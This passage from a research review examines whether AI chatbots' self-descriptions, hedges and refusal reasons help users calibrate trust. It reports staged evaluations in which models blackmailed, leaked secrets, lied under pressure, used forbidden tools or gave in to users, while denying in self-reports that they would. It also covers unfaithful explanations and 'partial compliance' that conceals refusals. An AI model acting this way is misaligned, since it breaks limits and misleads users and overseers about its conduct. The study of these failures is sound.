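They then showed Llama the actual questions and the user's objections, and asked it to predict what it would do in each case. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its behaviour, while the average rate at which the other models gave in had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's behaviour. Someone who wants to know whether Llama gives in more easily on law or on chemistry would therefore learn more from how other chatbots behave than from asking Llama.

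Some models' self-assessments on this evaluation were worse than uninformative, because the models rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave in most.

### How much there was to know

A model can't show knowledge of itself on a task where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated what share of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is not explained by the other models' average. The share is about 4% for accuracy on exam questions, because all the models do worse on the same subjects, and about 97% for breaking the airline's rules.

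Another weakness of the airline evaluation as a test of self-knowledge is that the models saw only the opening of a long exchange with a customer. They may have failed because they couldn't foresee how it would develop. The evaluation of demographic bias is a better test. It asks for a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, so the models could see everything relevant, and about 76% of the variation was specific to the model. In that evaluation, the question about the model itself and the question about AI agents in general both scored 0.26.

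The models' answers contained some information about themselves. After the researchers controlled for what other models' behaviour predicted, the models' answers about themselves still correlated with their own behaviour at 0.12 when they had seen the exact questions. Some of that correlation could come from reading the questions well, which would help in predicting any model. When the models had seen only a description of the situation, the remaining correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

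### The favourable bias of the first person

The word "you" did consistently lower predictions of misbehaviour. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. The next table shows how far each kind of prediction was from the measured rate when the models had only a description of the situation. A minus sign means the model predicted too low a rate.

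| Behaviour | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a wrong exam answer because it earns more points | −2 points | +31 points |
| Giving up a right answer when the user objects | −8 | +5 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | −12 | −5 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die, in staged scenarios | −33 | −17 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | −42 | −35 |
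| Answering exam questions correctly | −8 | −15 |

In the last row, where a high rate reflects well on the model, the first person raised the prediction. That counts against the idea that "you" just lowers every prediction.

The shift did not always make the answers less accurate. On the exam with points, the models were nearly right about themselves and far too pessimistic about AI agents in general. Over all nine evaluations, the typical error was 25 points when the models were asked about themselves and 27 when they were asked about AI agents in general. Asking about AI agents in general therefore produced answers that were less one-sided but no more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it deserves less weight than the comparisons they had planned.

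The paper offers a good explanation of the bias. A model asked "would you" tends to reply with a policy ("I would not") and give a rate of exactly zero. When asked about assistants in general, the same model gives an estimate, and may reason that a typical assistant will pay a lot of attention to how confident the user sounds. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about the self were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about AI agents in general. Spelling out the misbehaviour made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average estimate of its own rate on the exam with points was 75%, but this fell to 0% when the question described the behaviour as picking the wrong answer for points.

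This matters for trust because people use such statements as reassurance. On the test with the forbidden tool, every model said it would not use the tool, regardless of its actual record. Any extra trust that comes from such a denial is therefore unwarranted, as Jacovi and colleagues define the term. A statement of policy can still indicate what the developer wants the model to do, but it isn't evidence of how often the model does it.

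### Explanations of single decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make a decision and explain it, then tested whether the explanation helped someone else predict the model's next decision.

For example, a model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and gives its reasons. The researchers then take a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Five AI models see both descriptions and the first decision, and predict what the original model will decide about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers repeated this for 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which also cover subjects such as income, employee turnover and moral dilemmas.

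The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations remove:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations added 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, a gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

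Explanations could also mislead. For the ten models whose results the paper lists, all five predictors guessed wrong in about 6–15% of cases despite having the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car drive on, and explained that it was following "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve. Anyone who believed the explanation would have expected it to let the car drive on again.

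The average gain was 42.8% for decisions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. None of the seven datasets involves refusals, but models most often give ethical reasons when they refuse harmful requests, so the low figure for moral dilemmas suggests that the gain for refusals may also be small.

### Why both results can be true

The models in the two studies make different kinds of statement. In the study by Blandfort and Pawar, a model has to estimate how often it does something across a whole class of situations. To do that well, it would need something like a record of its own behaviour, which it doesn't have unless someone supplies one. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, a model names the features that matter in a single case, and the predictors apply those features to a nearly identical case.

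Suppose the farm supplier's assistant tells the manager, "I rarely refuse questions about chemicals." She has little reason to believe this forecast. If the assistant says, "I didn't answer because the product is labeled toxic," she can ask about a product without that label and see whether it answers. The explanation may help her predict the next reply even if the assistant couldn't have said how often it refuses.

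The headline numbers also come from different comparisons. The gain of 11% to 36.5% is what explanations add to having no explanation at all. The disappointing result for self-reports comes from comparing them with answers that leave the self out. Mayne and colleagues made a comparison closer to that one by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision:

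| Explained model's family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Explanations from an outsider therefore provided about 88–95% of the benefit. The explanations were useful mostly because they gave a sensible account of why a model would decide that way, which any capable model can write after reading the case and the decision.

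The rest of the benefit, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depended on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues attribute it to privileged access. Some of it may come from the model's written reasoning, which the outsider did not see, although the Gemma models had an advantage without writing any. A simpler possible explanation is that a model explaining its decision reads the case again with the same parameters, so it tends to find the same features important, whereas an outsider may have reached the same decision for other reasons. Lindsey describes a similar argument about earlier experiments, that models are best at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. This kind of advantage helps the listener, but it doesn't require the model to observe how it made the decision.

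### Training a model to predict its own answers

If models describe themselves poorly because their training doesn't reward accurate self-description, developers could reward it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* shows that this can produce large gains on a narrow task. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded whether removing the hint changed its answer. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. In a second task, the copy had to predict the effect of replacing part of the model's internal activity with activity from a different sentence.

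| Model making the predictions about Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint: fully correct | Replacing internal activity: fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task | 58.1% | 54.1% |

Before training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed.

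The paper takes Qwen's lead over Llama as evidence of privileged access. But in a third task, where models learned to describe what activates particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2. The two models are closely related, so resemblance may again explain the result. The trained copy also describes the original model, whose behaviour the researchers held fixed, rather than the slightly different model it became through training.

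### Gains that often stay where they were taught

A model that learns to report the effect of a hint may have learned only about hints. According to *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Peter Hase and Christopher Potts found that one training method improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but by only 2 points on more general questions.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests models with nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. Models have to predict, for example, whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer, how likely they are to be right, or which part of a prompt affects them most. The score is the improvement over a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer, so a model that does no better than the rule scores 0. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored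 0.147.

Two frontier models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved a school maths problem whose answer is 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini did so in all 10. Both had answered no when asked beforehand whether the addition would change their answer.

Zeng and colleagues then trained three smaller models with reinforcement learning on questions built from about 100 other datasets. All three improved overall, but sometimes only slightly, as when Qwen3-8B went from 0.108 to 0.120. Part of the gain came from models learning to reply in a format the scoring program could read. Better self-prediction accounted for 88% of the improvement in Qwen3-8B, 45% in Llama-3.1-8B and 38% in GPT-OSS-20B.

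Training on one kind of question often helped with others, but not reliably. Training only on long conversations improved two of the models on the main test and made Qwen3-8B worse. The researchers also tested the two models released with *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* on predicting a full reply, a task those models had not learned. Both scored about −0.38, well below the simple rule. An unreadable reply gets the worst possible score on this test, so these scores may understate the models' ability to make the predictions.

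The trained models also weren't consistently the best predictors of their own behaviour. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B were each better at predicting themselves than at predicting each other. General ability seems to matter at least as much as being the model whose behaviour is predicted.

The broadest transfer comes from training on ordinary conversations. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that looks for surprising behaviour in real chats and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one chat, Gemma-3-27B had to describe a short function that picks a random number, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts because the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", misled it. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The researchers trained models on thousands of such experiments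 to answer yes or no to questions like "If the inputs had different names, would your description change?" The models improved on new conversations from a different source and on questions with hints, which their training had not included.

A yes-or-no answer helps only users who already suspect the cause. Other users need the model to name the cause unprompted, and Karvonen and colleagues got mixed results when they trained models to do that.

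This kind of training could be valuable for refusals. The farm manager would like to know whether the assistant would answer if she explained that she wants to store the products safely. She is asking whether an edit to the prompt would change the reply, and an accurate answer would give her recourse. Some questions in the tests by Zeng and colleagues are of this sort, with refusal as the behaviour to predict. Zeng and colleagues warn that the same information would help an attacker find wording that gets a harmful request through, so developers have a reason to limit it for the requests that matter most.

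### Training changes the model it describes

Blandfort and Pawar tried to train models to have the broad self-knowledge they had found missing. They first repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues used, in which a model learns to predict features of its next reply. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models also made large or moderate gains on single prompts, with little change in how well their general self-reports matched their behaviour.

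The researchers suggest that the two abilities draw on different information. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains much of what will determine the reply, so training only has to connect that activity to a report. But its activity during any one conversation does not contain the rate at which it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. Training can teach the model that rate, but only as a memorised fact like any other. They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it inside a model.

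Training models on figures for their own general tendencies made them much better at predicting those tendencies, but it also changed the tendencies. The change was small in Gemma-4-31B and large in Llama-3.3-70B, whose self-descriptions after training partly described the model as it was before. The same problem arises whenever a developer updates a commercial chatbot, because a self-description that was accurate before the update may describe only the old model.

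In 2025, OpenAI researchers also published work on training models to confess. Mayne and colleagues cite it as one sign that training can make models report internal information more accurately, and they think such training might make explanations more faithful too. That is plausible but would need its own test, given how often gains have failed to transfer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* warns that more faithful self-descriptions could lead users to overestimate how trustworthy a model is.

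A developer could instead give the system a record of its measured behaviour to consult. Models predicted their own behaviour better when they saw their past rates, but Claude Sonnet 4 predicted it even better from the same record, so the useful information was in the record. An assistant with such a record could say "I get about one in five questions like this wrong" without any insight into itself. The statement would be as accurate as the measurements behind it, provided the developer repeated them after each update.

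## What "I'm not sure" does to users' reliance

A user who reads "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1987" needs to know whether answers that begin this way are wrong more often than others, not why the chatbot was unsure. Of the limits that chatbots describe, doubt about a particular answer has the clearest evidence of helping people. But it helps reliably only if hedged answers are in fact wrong more often and users respond to the hedge by checking the answer or giving it less weight.

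### Hedges placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the second condition by asking 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", which the researchers had taken almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Everyone could search the web.

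One of the three AI groups read answers with no hedges. In the other two, half the answers were hedged, with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." for one group and impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like..." for the other. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four, and the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right.

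| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with "I'm not sure" | AI with "It's not clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 58.4%* | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 |
| Correct final answers | 74.2%* | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% |

Asterisks mark statistically significant differences from the group that saw no hedges. First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and raised their accuracy by about 9 percentage points. They did not change people's general beliefs about the system's trustworthiness, so a questionnaire on those beliefs alone would have missed the effect. People without AI did at least as well as any other group, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

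The uninformative hedges in this experiment probably helped by prompting participants to check the AI's answers. In the first-person group, 34% said they had used their own web search when the AI hedged, compared with 23% when it didn't, and a search is more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one. Random hedges couldn't help in the earlier example with 100 answers because the user had no other way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

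### What random hedges would do in a better system

Few people would use a medical chatbot that was wrong half the time, and the benefit of random hedges depends heavily on that error rate. When the AI was wrong, adding "I'm not sure" raised the share of participants who answered correctly from 43.6% to 52.0%. When the AI was right, it lowered that share from 92.2% to 89.2%. If people responded in the same way to a system with accuracy p, a random hedge would change their accuracy, in percentage points, by:

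change = 8.4(1 − p) − 3.0p

A random hedge would have no effect on users' accuracy if the system were right about 74% of the time. If the system were right 95% of the time, each random hedge would lower users' accuracy by about 2.4 points. To avoid that loss, the system would have to be about seven times as likely to hedge on a wrong answer as on a right one.

These figures are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, and people might react differently to hedges from a system they had found reliable. But the more accurate a system is, the more important it is that it hedges on the answers it gets wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't justify adding "I'm not sure" to answers indiscriminately, and Kim and colleagues warn developers and regulators against generalising from it without further tests on users.

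### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues studied what happens when hedges do carry information. After reading a model's explanation, their 301 participants estimated the probability that its answer was correct. The researchers also measured the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the answer it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

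People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated the two fairly well. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 means guessing.

| Model | Questions | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
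| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three lengths. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". A long explanation after "I'm not sure" may therefore weaken the warning.

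The researchers then kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as a "not sure" explanation for an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In this subset, calibration and discrimination improved for all three models. This was a simulation, since nobody used a system that always hedged appropriately. Participants had seen many mismatched hedges and might have relied even more on consistently accurate ones. On the other hand, the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, which gave hedging more opportunity to help than it would have in ordinary use.

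Judging the AI better did not help people answer better themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. These participants had only their own knowledge to rely on, whereas those in the medical experiment could search the web. People can use a hedge to tell which answers to doubt, but they need another source to find the right answer.

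The researchers in this study measured a probability and used a rule to select the matching words, so the accurate hedges didn't depend on self-knowledge. A developer could build the same rule into a product.

### What the word "I" adds

In the medical experiment, first-person hedges had larger effects than impersonal ones on every measure in the table, but the difference was statistically significant only for willingness to use the system. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" makes people more accurate than "It's not clear" does.

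The results for individual answers suggest that the two hedges may work differently. The impersonal hedge lowered agreement with the hedged answer by 14 points, from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge lowered it by only 6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. But people in the first-person group were more careful with answers that had no hedge. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, 43.6% of them answered correctly, compared with about 33% in each of the other AI groups.

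One explanation is that "I'm not sure" made people doubt the system, while "It's not clear" made them doubt the particular answer. Participants' accounts fit this. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting sources or a hard question. General suspicion was useful here because the AI was so unreliable. If its hedges had tracked its errors, it would have been more useful for people to doubt only the hedged answers.

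The phrases also differ in meaning. If a chatbot tells the farm manager "It's not clear whether these products can share a shed", she may conclude that nobody knows. "I'm not sure" means only that the chatbot is unsure, so the safety data sheet may still have the answer. A few participants in the medical experiment thought the AI hedged to seem more human or to avoid blame. Anyone who believes that has little reason to treat a hedge as evidence about the answer.

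Larger experiments have found no simple effect of the pronoun. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 Americans answers from a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system". The first person increased trust in answers to medical questions, but not in every context. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with 1,530 adults from four generations, and the youngest group, aged 18 to 26, differed from the others. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) gives a more favourable reading of the earlier research, in which "I" and emotive language make a system more credible, but a single failure then causes a sharper backlash. That reading combines the pronoun with other human-like cues, so it doesn't isolate the effect of "I".

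Some of those other cues are clearly associated with trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied chatbots' manner across more than 2,000 conversations with 115 people. Warmth and competence both predicted trust, but only a competent manner is obviously connected to being right. Reminders that the speaker is a machine seem to reduce trust. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports that people liked a chatbot less, and had less cognitive trust in it, when it included disclaimers about being an AI, which are equally true whether its answers are right or wrong.

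### Stated certainty in displayed reasoning

Many chatbots now show users a version of their reasoning, where they can also express confidence or doubt. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people check simple factual claims with an AI's help. Each participant saw six answers with step-by-step reasoning, half of which contained a deliberate error. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty ("I am confident in my reasoning"), a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. The study paired each type of ending with both sound and flawed reasoning, so the ending was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound.

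| | Accepted the AI's answer | Trust in the answer (1–5) | Confidence in own decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ends with certainty | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Reasoning ends with doubt | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |
| Sound reasoning | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |

Acceptance differed by 12 points between stated certainty and stated doubt, and by 8 points between sound and flawed reasoning. One uninformative sentence about confidence therefore affected people at least as much as an error in the reasoning.

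More caution wasn't necessarily better in this experiment. In Sun and colleagues' example, the AI correctly replies that Miami is not on the American West Coast, even when its reasoning first places Miami in California. A user would be wrong to reject that answer because the AI sounded hesitant. The questions were easy and the sample was small, but the result suggests that people respond readily to both doubt and confidence, which makes it more important that models express both accurately.

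### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

Current models vary widely in how accurately they state their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% can expect to score 0.1875.

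Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both scoring 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. But five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%, and many of the confident answers were wrong. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, so the stated confidence of a chatbot's free or cheap version may be much less trustworthy than that of the flagship.

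Good calibration on short questions may not extend to harder work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled 10.3%. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.351, whereas stating 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09. A well-calibrated model would succeed on about 62% of the problems to which it gave a 62% chance, even if it chose the problems itself. But the result covers only one model in one field, and only problems that the model expected to solve.

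Most users see confidence expressed in words, not percentages. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared verbal hedges, stated percentages and internal probabilities in 23 open models. These had 1 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. On multiple-choice questions, internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by hedges and then stated percentages. On open-ended questions, hedges did slightly better than internal probabilities, but the hedges' expected calibration error was still 49 points.

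Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models' explanations don't convey their internal confidence. Human judges may prefer detailed, convincing replies, so training on their preferences would reward models for sounding sure. Or a model that has committed to an answer may then write whatever text best supports it. The study didn't test either possibility, and both could be true.

Differences in how readers interpret hedges are another source of error. Terranova and colleagues asked 7 to 10 native speakers of each of seven languages what range of confidence a hedge conveyed. English speakers typically gave a range about 23 points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest hedges as more confident than most others did, and Japanese speakers read strong statements as less confident. Even a model that used a hedge consistently could therefore give users in different countries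 different impressions.

Models don't use hedges very consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked whether a model might have its own stable meanings for words like "perhaps". They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions, estimating a model's confidence in a statement by how rarely it contradicted that statement when it answered the question again. If someone learned what each hedge meant on one set of questions and applied those meanings to another, their estimates of the model's confidence would be off by 12 to 29 points on average, depending on the model.

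The models seemed to rank their hedges in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When the researchers left out unhedged statements, the average correlation between the rankings on different question sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For models like these, the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice between "probably" and "possibly". But a hedge indicates only that the model might answer differently if asked again, which doesn't mean its answer is wrong.

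## How users respond when a refusal comes with a reason

Unlike a hedged answer, a refusal gives the user nothing to check, so a stated reason may be all they have to go on when deciding whether to reword the question, ask elsewhere or give up. Researchers have mostly measured how people feel about the refusal rather than how they make that decision.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed each of 599 people in the United States 18 general questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with a chatbot's reply to each question. The researchers prepared the replies in advance. Some were right, some contained invented information, and some were refusals. People in one group saw no refusals, those in two groups saw two refusals each, and those in another two groups saw four each. Of the two groups that saw the same number of refusals, one saw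 refusals without a reason, which read "I'm unable to answer that question", with slight variations. The other saw the same sentence followed by a reason, either "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information".

Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for the refusals:

| | Without a reason | With a reason |
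|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals in 18 replies | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals in 18 replies | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant, so reasons clearly reduced dissatisfaction only with the rare refusals. Reasons had no detectable effect on people's overall opinion of the system, measured by combining 13 ratings of qualities such as trustworthiness, competence and usefulness. So there is no sign that giving a reason made people trust the system more.

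### Wrong answers were more satisfying than refusals

In all four groups that saw refusals, participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals. In the group that saw no refusals, satisfaction ratings work out to about 3.0 for wrong answers and 3.8 for right ones on a five-point scale. People had some sense of which answers were wrong, since they rated them about 0.8 points less accurate than the right ones, also on a five-point scale.

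This is fairly weak evidence that people would rather have a false answer than none. Participants didn't know for certain which answers were wrong, hadn't asked the questions themselves, and lost nothing by believing a mistake. They also rated their satisfaction with "the AI's answer", which a refusal doesn't contain. A farm manager with two pesticides to store tonight might well prefer a refusal to an answer she knew was wrong.

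The ratings still matter, because developers train models on people's preferences. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn that guessing earns more reward than declining to answer.

The researchers also measured need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. Participants who scored high on it rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above those that refused, while other participants had no significant preference. High scorers' accuracy ratings for right and wrong answers also differed by only 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for low scorers. The people who most like a system that always answers may therefore be somewhat worse at noticing its mistakes.

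### Do refusals make the other answers more credible?

If a system refuses mainly when it would have been wrong, its remaining answers deserve more trust. Suppose it would get 70 of 100 questions right, and it refuses 20, including 15 it would have got wrong. It then gets 65 of the remaining 80 right, or 81%.

Participants rated the answers from systems that refused as no more accurate or confident than those from the system that never refused. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users do not automatically recognize caution as a sign of good judgment.

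In this experiment, however, systems that refused more often were no more accurate when they did answer. Every group saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so participants would have been mistaken to trust the refusing systems more. The result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a few refusals don't give a system unearned credibility. To test whether people can learn that a system's refusals are well chosen, researchers would have to vary how well chosen they are.

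### Two interchangeable reasons

The reasons in this experiment were unrelated to any real cause. The researchers rotated the refusals across questions, balanced the two reasons across them, and had a verified correct answer to every question, which other participants saw. Nahar and colleagues caution that the reasons should not be read as reports of a model's internal state.

Participants gave the same ratings whether the stated reason was missing information or a conflict between sources. A user may be able to supply missing information, but one more document may not settle a conflict. Participants had no use for this difference because they only had to rate the reply. Their equal ratings show that satisfaction is a poor measure of whether people understood the reasons, but they don't show that participants ignored them.

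Psychologists have found that giving a reason can make people more likely to grant a request, even when the reason contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of other people at a photocopier. When the request was small, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, and better than no reason. The empty reason didn't help when the request was large. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tried such "placebic" explanations in a system that recommended food, and people reported about as much trust as they did with real explanations. The study had only 30 participants in three groups, which is too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

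The photocopier results look a little like those for refusals, since in both a reason helped when the imposition was small and did little when it was large. But the comparison is limited, because Langer and colleagues measured whether people granted a favour, not how they felt when someone denied them one. Nahar and colleagues also used reasons that weren't empty. In both, they attributed the refusal to the available information and not to anything the user did wrong, which may be what people liked. A fair test would need another group that saw an empty reason, such as "I'm unable to answer because I can't answer that question."

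Repetition could also explain, more simply, why reasons stopped helping when refusals were frequent. Participants who saw two refusals read each reason once, whereas those who saw four read each reason twice and may have recognized a stock phrase the second time. If the problem was repetition rather than the number of refusals, four differently worded reasons might have worked better.

### Refusals that do not look like refusals

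An earlier paper, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one on technical limits and one on policy restrictions. There, too, people disliked brief refusals without a reason, finding them more frustrating than the other styles and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked refusals that redirected them to something else.

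Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, added a kind of refusal they call partial compliance. The reply stays on topic and sounds cooperative, but it is deliberately vague and never mentions that the system is holding anything back.

The 480 participants each made eight requests and received replies that GPT-4o had written beforehand, for a total of 3,840 evaluations. The requests sounded harmless, but the researchers assigned a good or bad motive to each. A participant who asked "How do vaccines work?" might be playing a medical student, or someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines don't work. Each participant received four full answers and one of each of the four kinds of refusal. The table shows the average ratings on seven-point scales, calculated from the effects the researchers report.

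| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Apparent transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

Adding a reason to a refusal mainly made the system seem more transparent, raising perceived transparency by about 1.5 points and satisfaction by about 0.8.

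Users' impressions of transparency can be a poor guide to how open a chatbot actually is. When the survey asked how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose, people rated partial compliance, in which the reply is designed to conceal a refusal, at 4.41, and replies that admitted the refusal and explained it at 4.25. The difference may be due to chance, but the explained refusals would have scored much higher if the ratings had reflected actual openness.

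The explained refusals were not truthful either. The researchers had GPT-4o write all five replies to a question at once, so the output that gave a reason for not answering also contained a full answer. Participants had no way to know this, so they could rate only how open the reply seemed.

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way of keeping people safe without annoying them, but it can miscalibrate trust by hiding the refusal. Suppose the supplier's assistant tells the farm manager that "storage needs depend on the products, and good ventilation is generally important." She may think this is its best advice, when it has refused to advise her. She would then have no reason to look at the safety data sheets or ask another system. A bare refusal would annoy her more, but she would know that she still needs an answer.

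Participants noticed that partial compliance left something out, and rated it 1.3 points lower than a full answer on how far the chatbot had complied with the request. But they rated bare refusals 4.2 points lower than a full answer, so many people seem to have taken partial compliance for a mediocre answer rather than a disguised refusal.

The assigned motive had almost no effect on how people rated the replies overall. But among participants who were refused, those with a bad motive reacted more negatively than those with a good one, even though their refusals were justified. The researchers couldn't check how well people kept to their roles, and someone pretending to plan a crime may not react as a criminal would. Still, if people dislike justified refusals at least as much as mistaken ones, we can't tell from their dissatisfaction whether a system is refusing the right requests.

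### Ethical refusals and technical ones

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used votes from Chatbot Arena instead of survey answers. On this website, people write their own prompt, see replies from two models, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled replies and applied it to 49,938 pairs of replies. The classifier separated ethical refusals, which concern safety, law or propriety, from technical refusals, which arise because the model lacks an ability or information. It also identified replies that mentioned an ethical or technical limit but still attempted the task.

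| Reply | Share of comparisons won | Share won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 30% | 25% |
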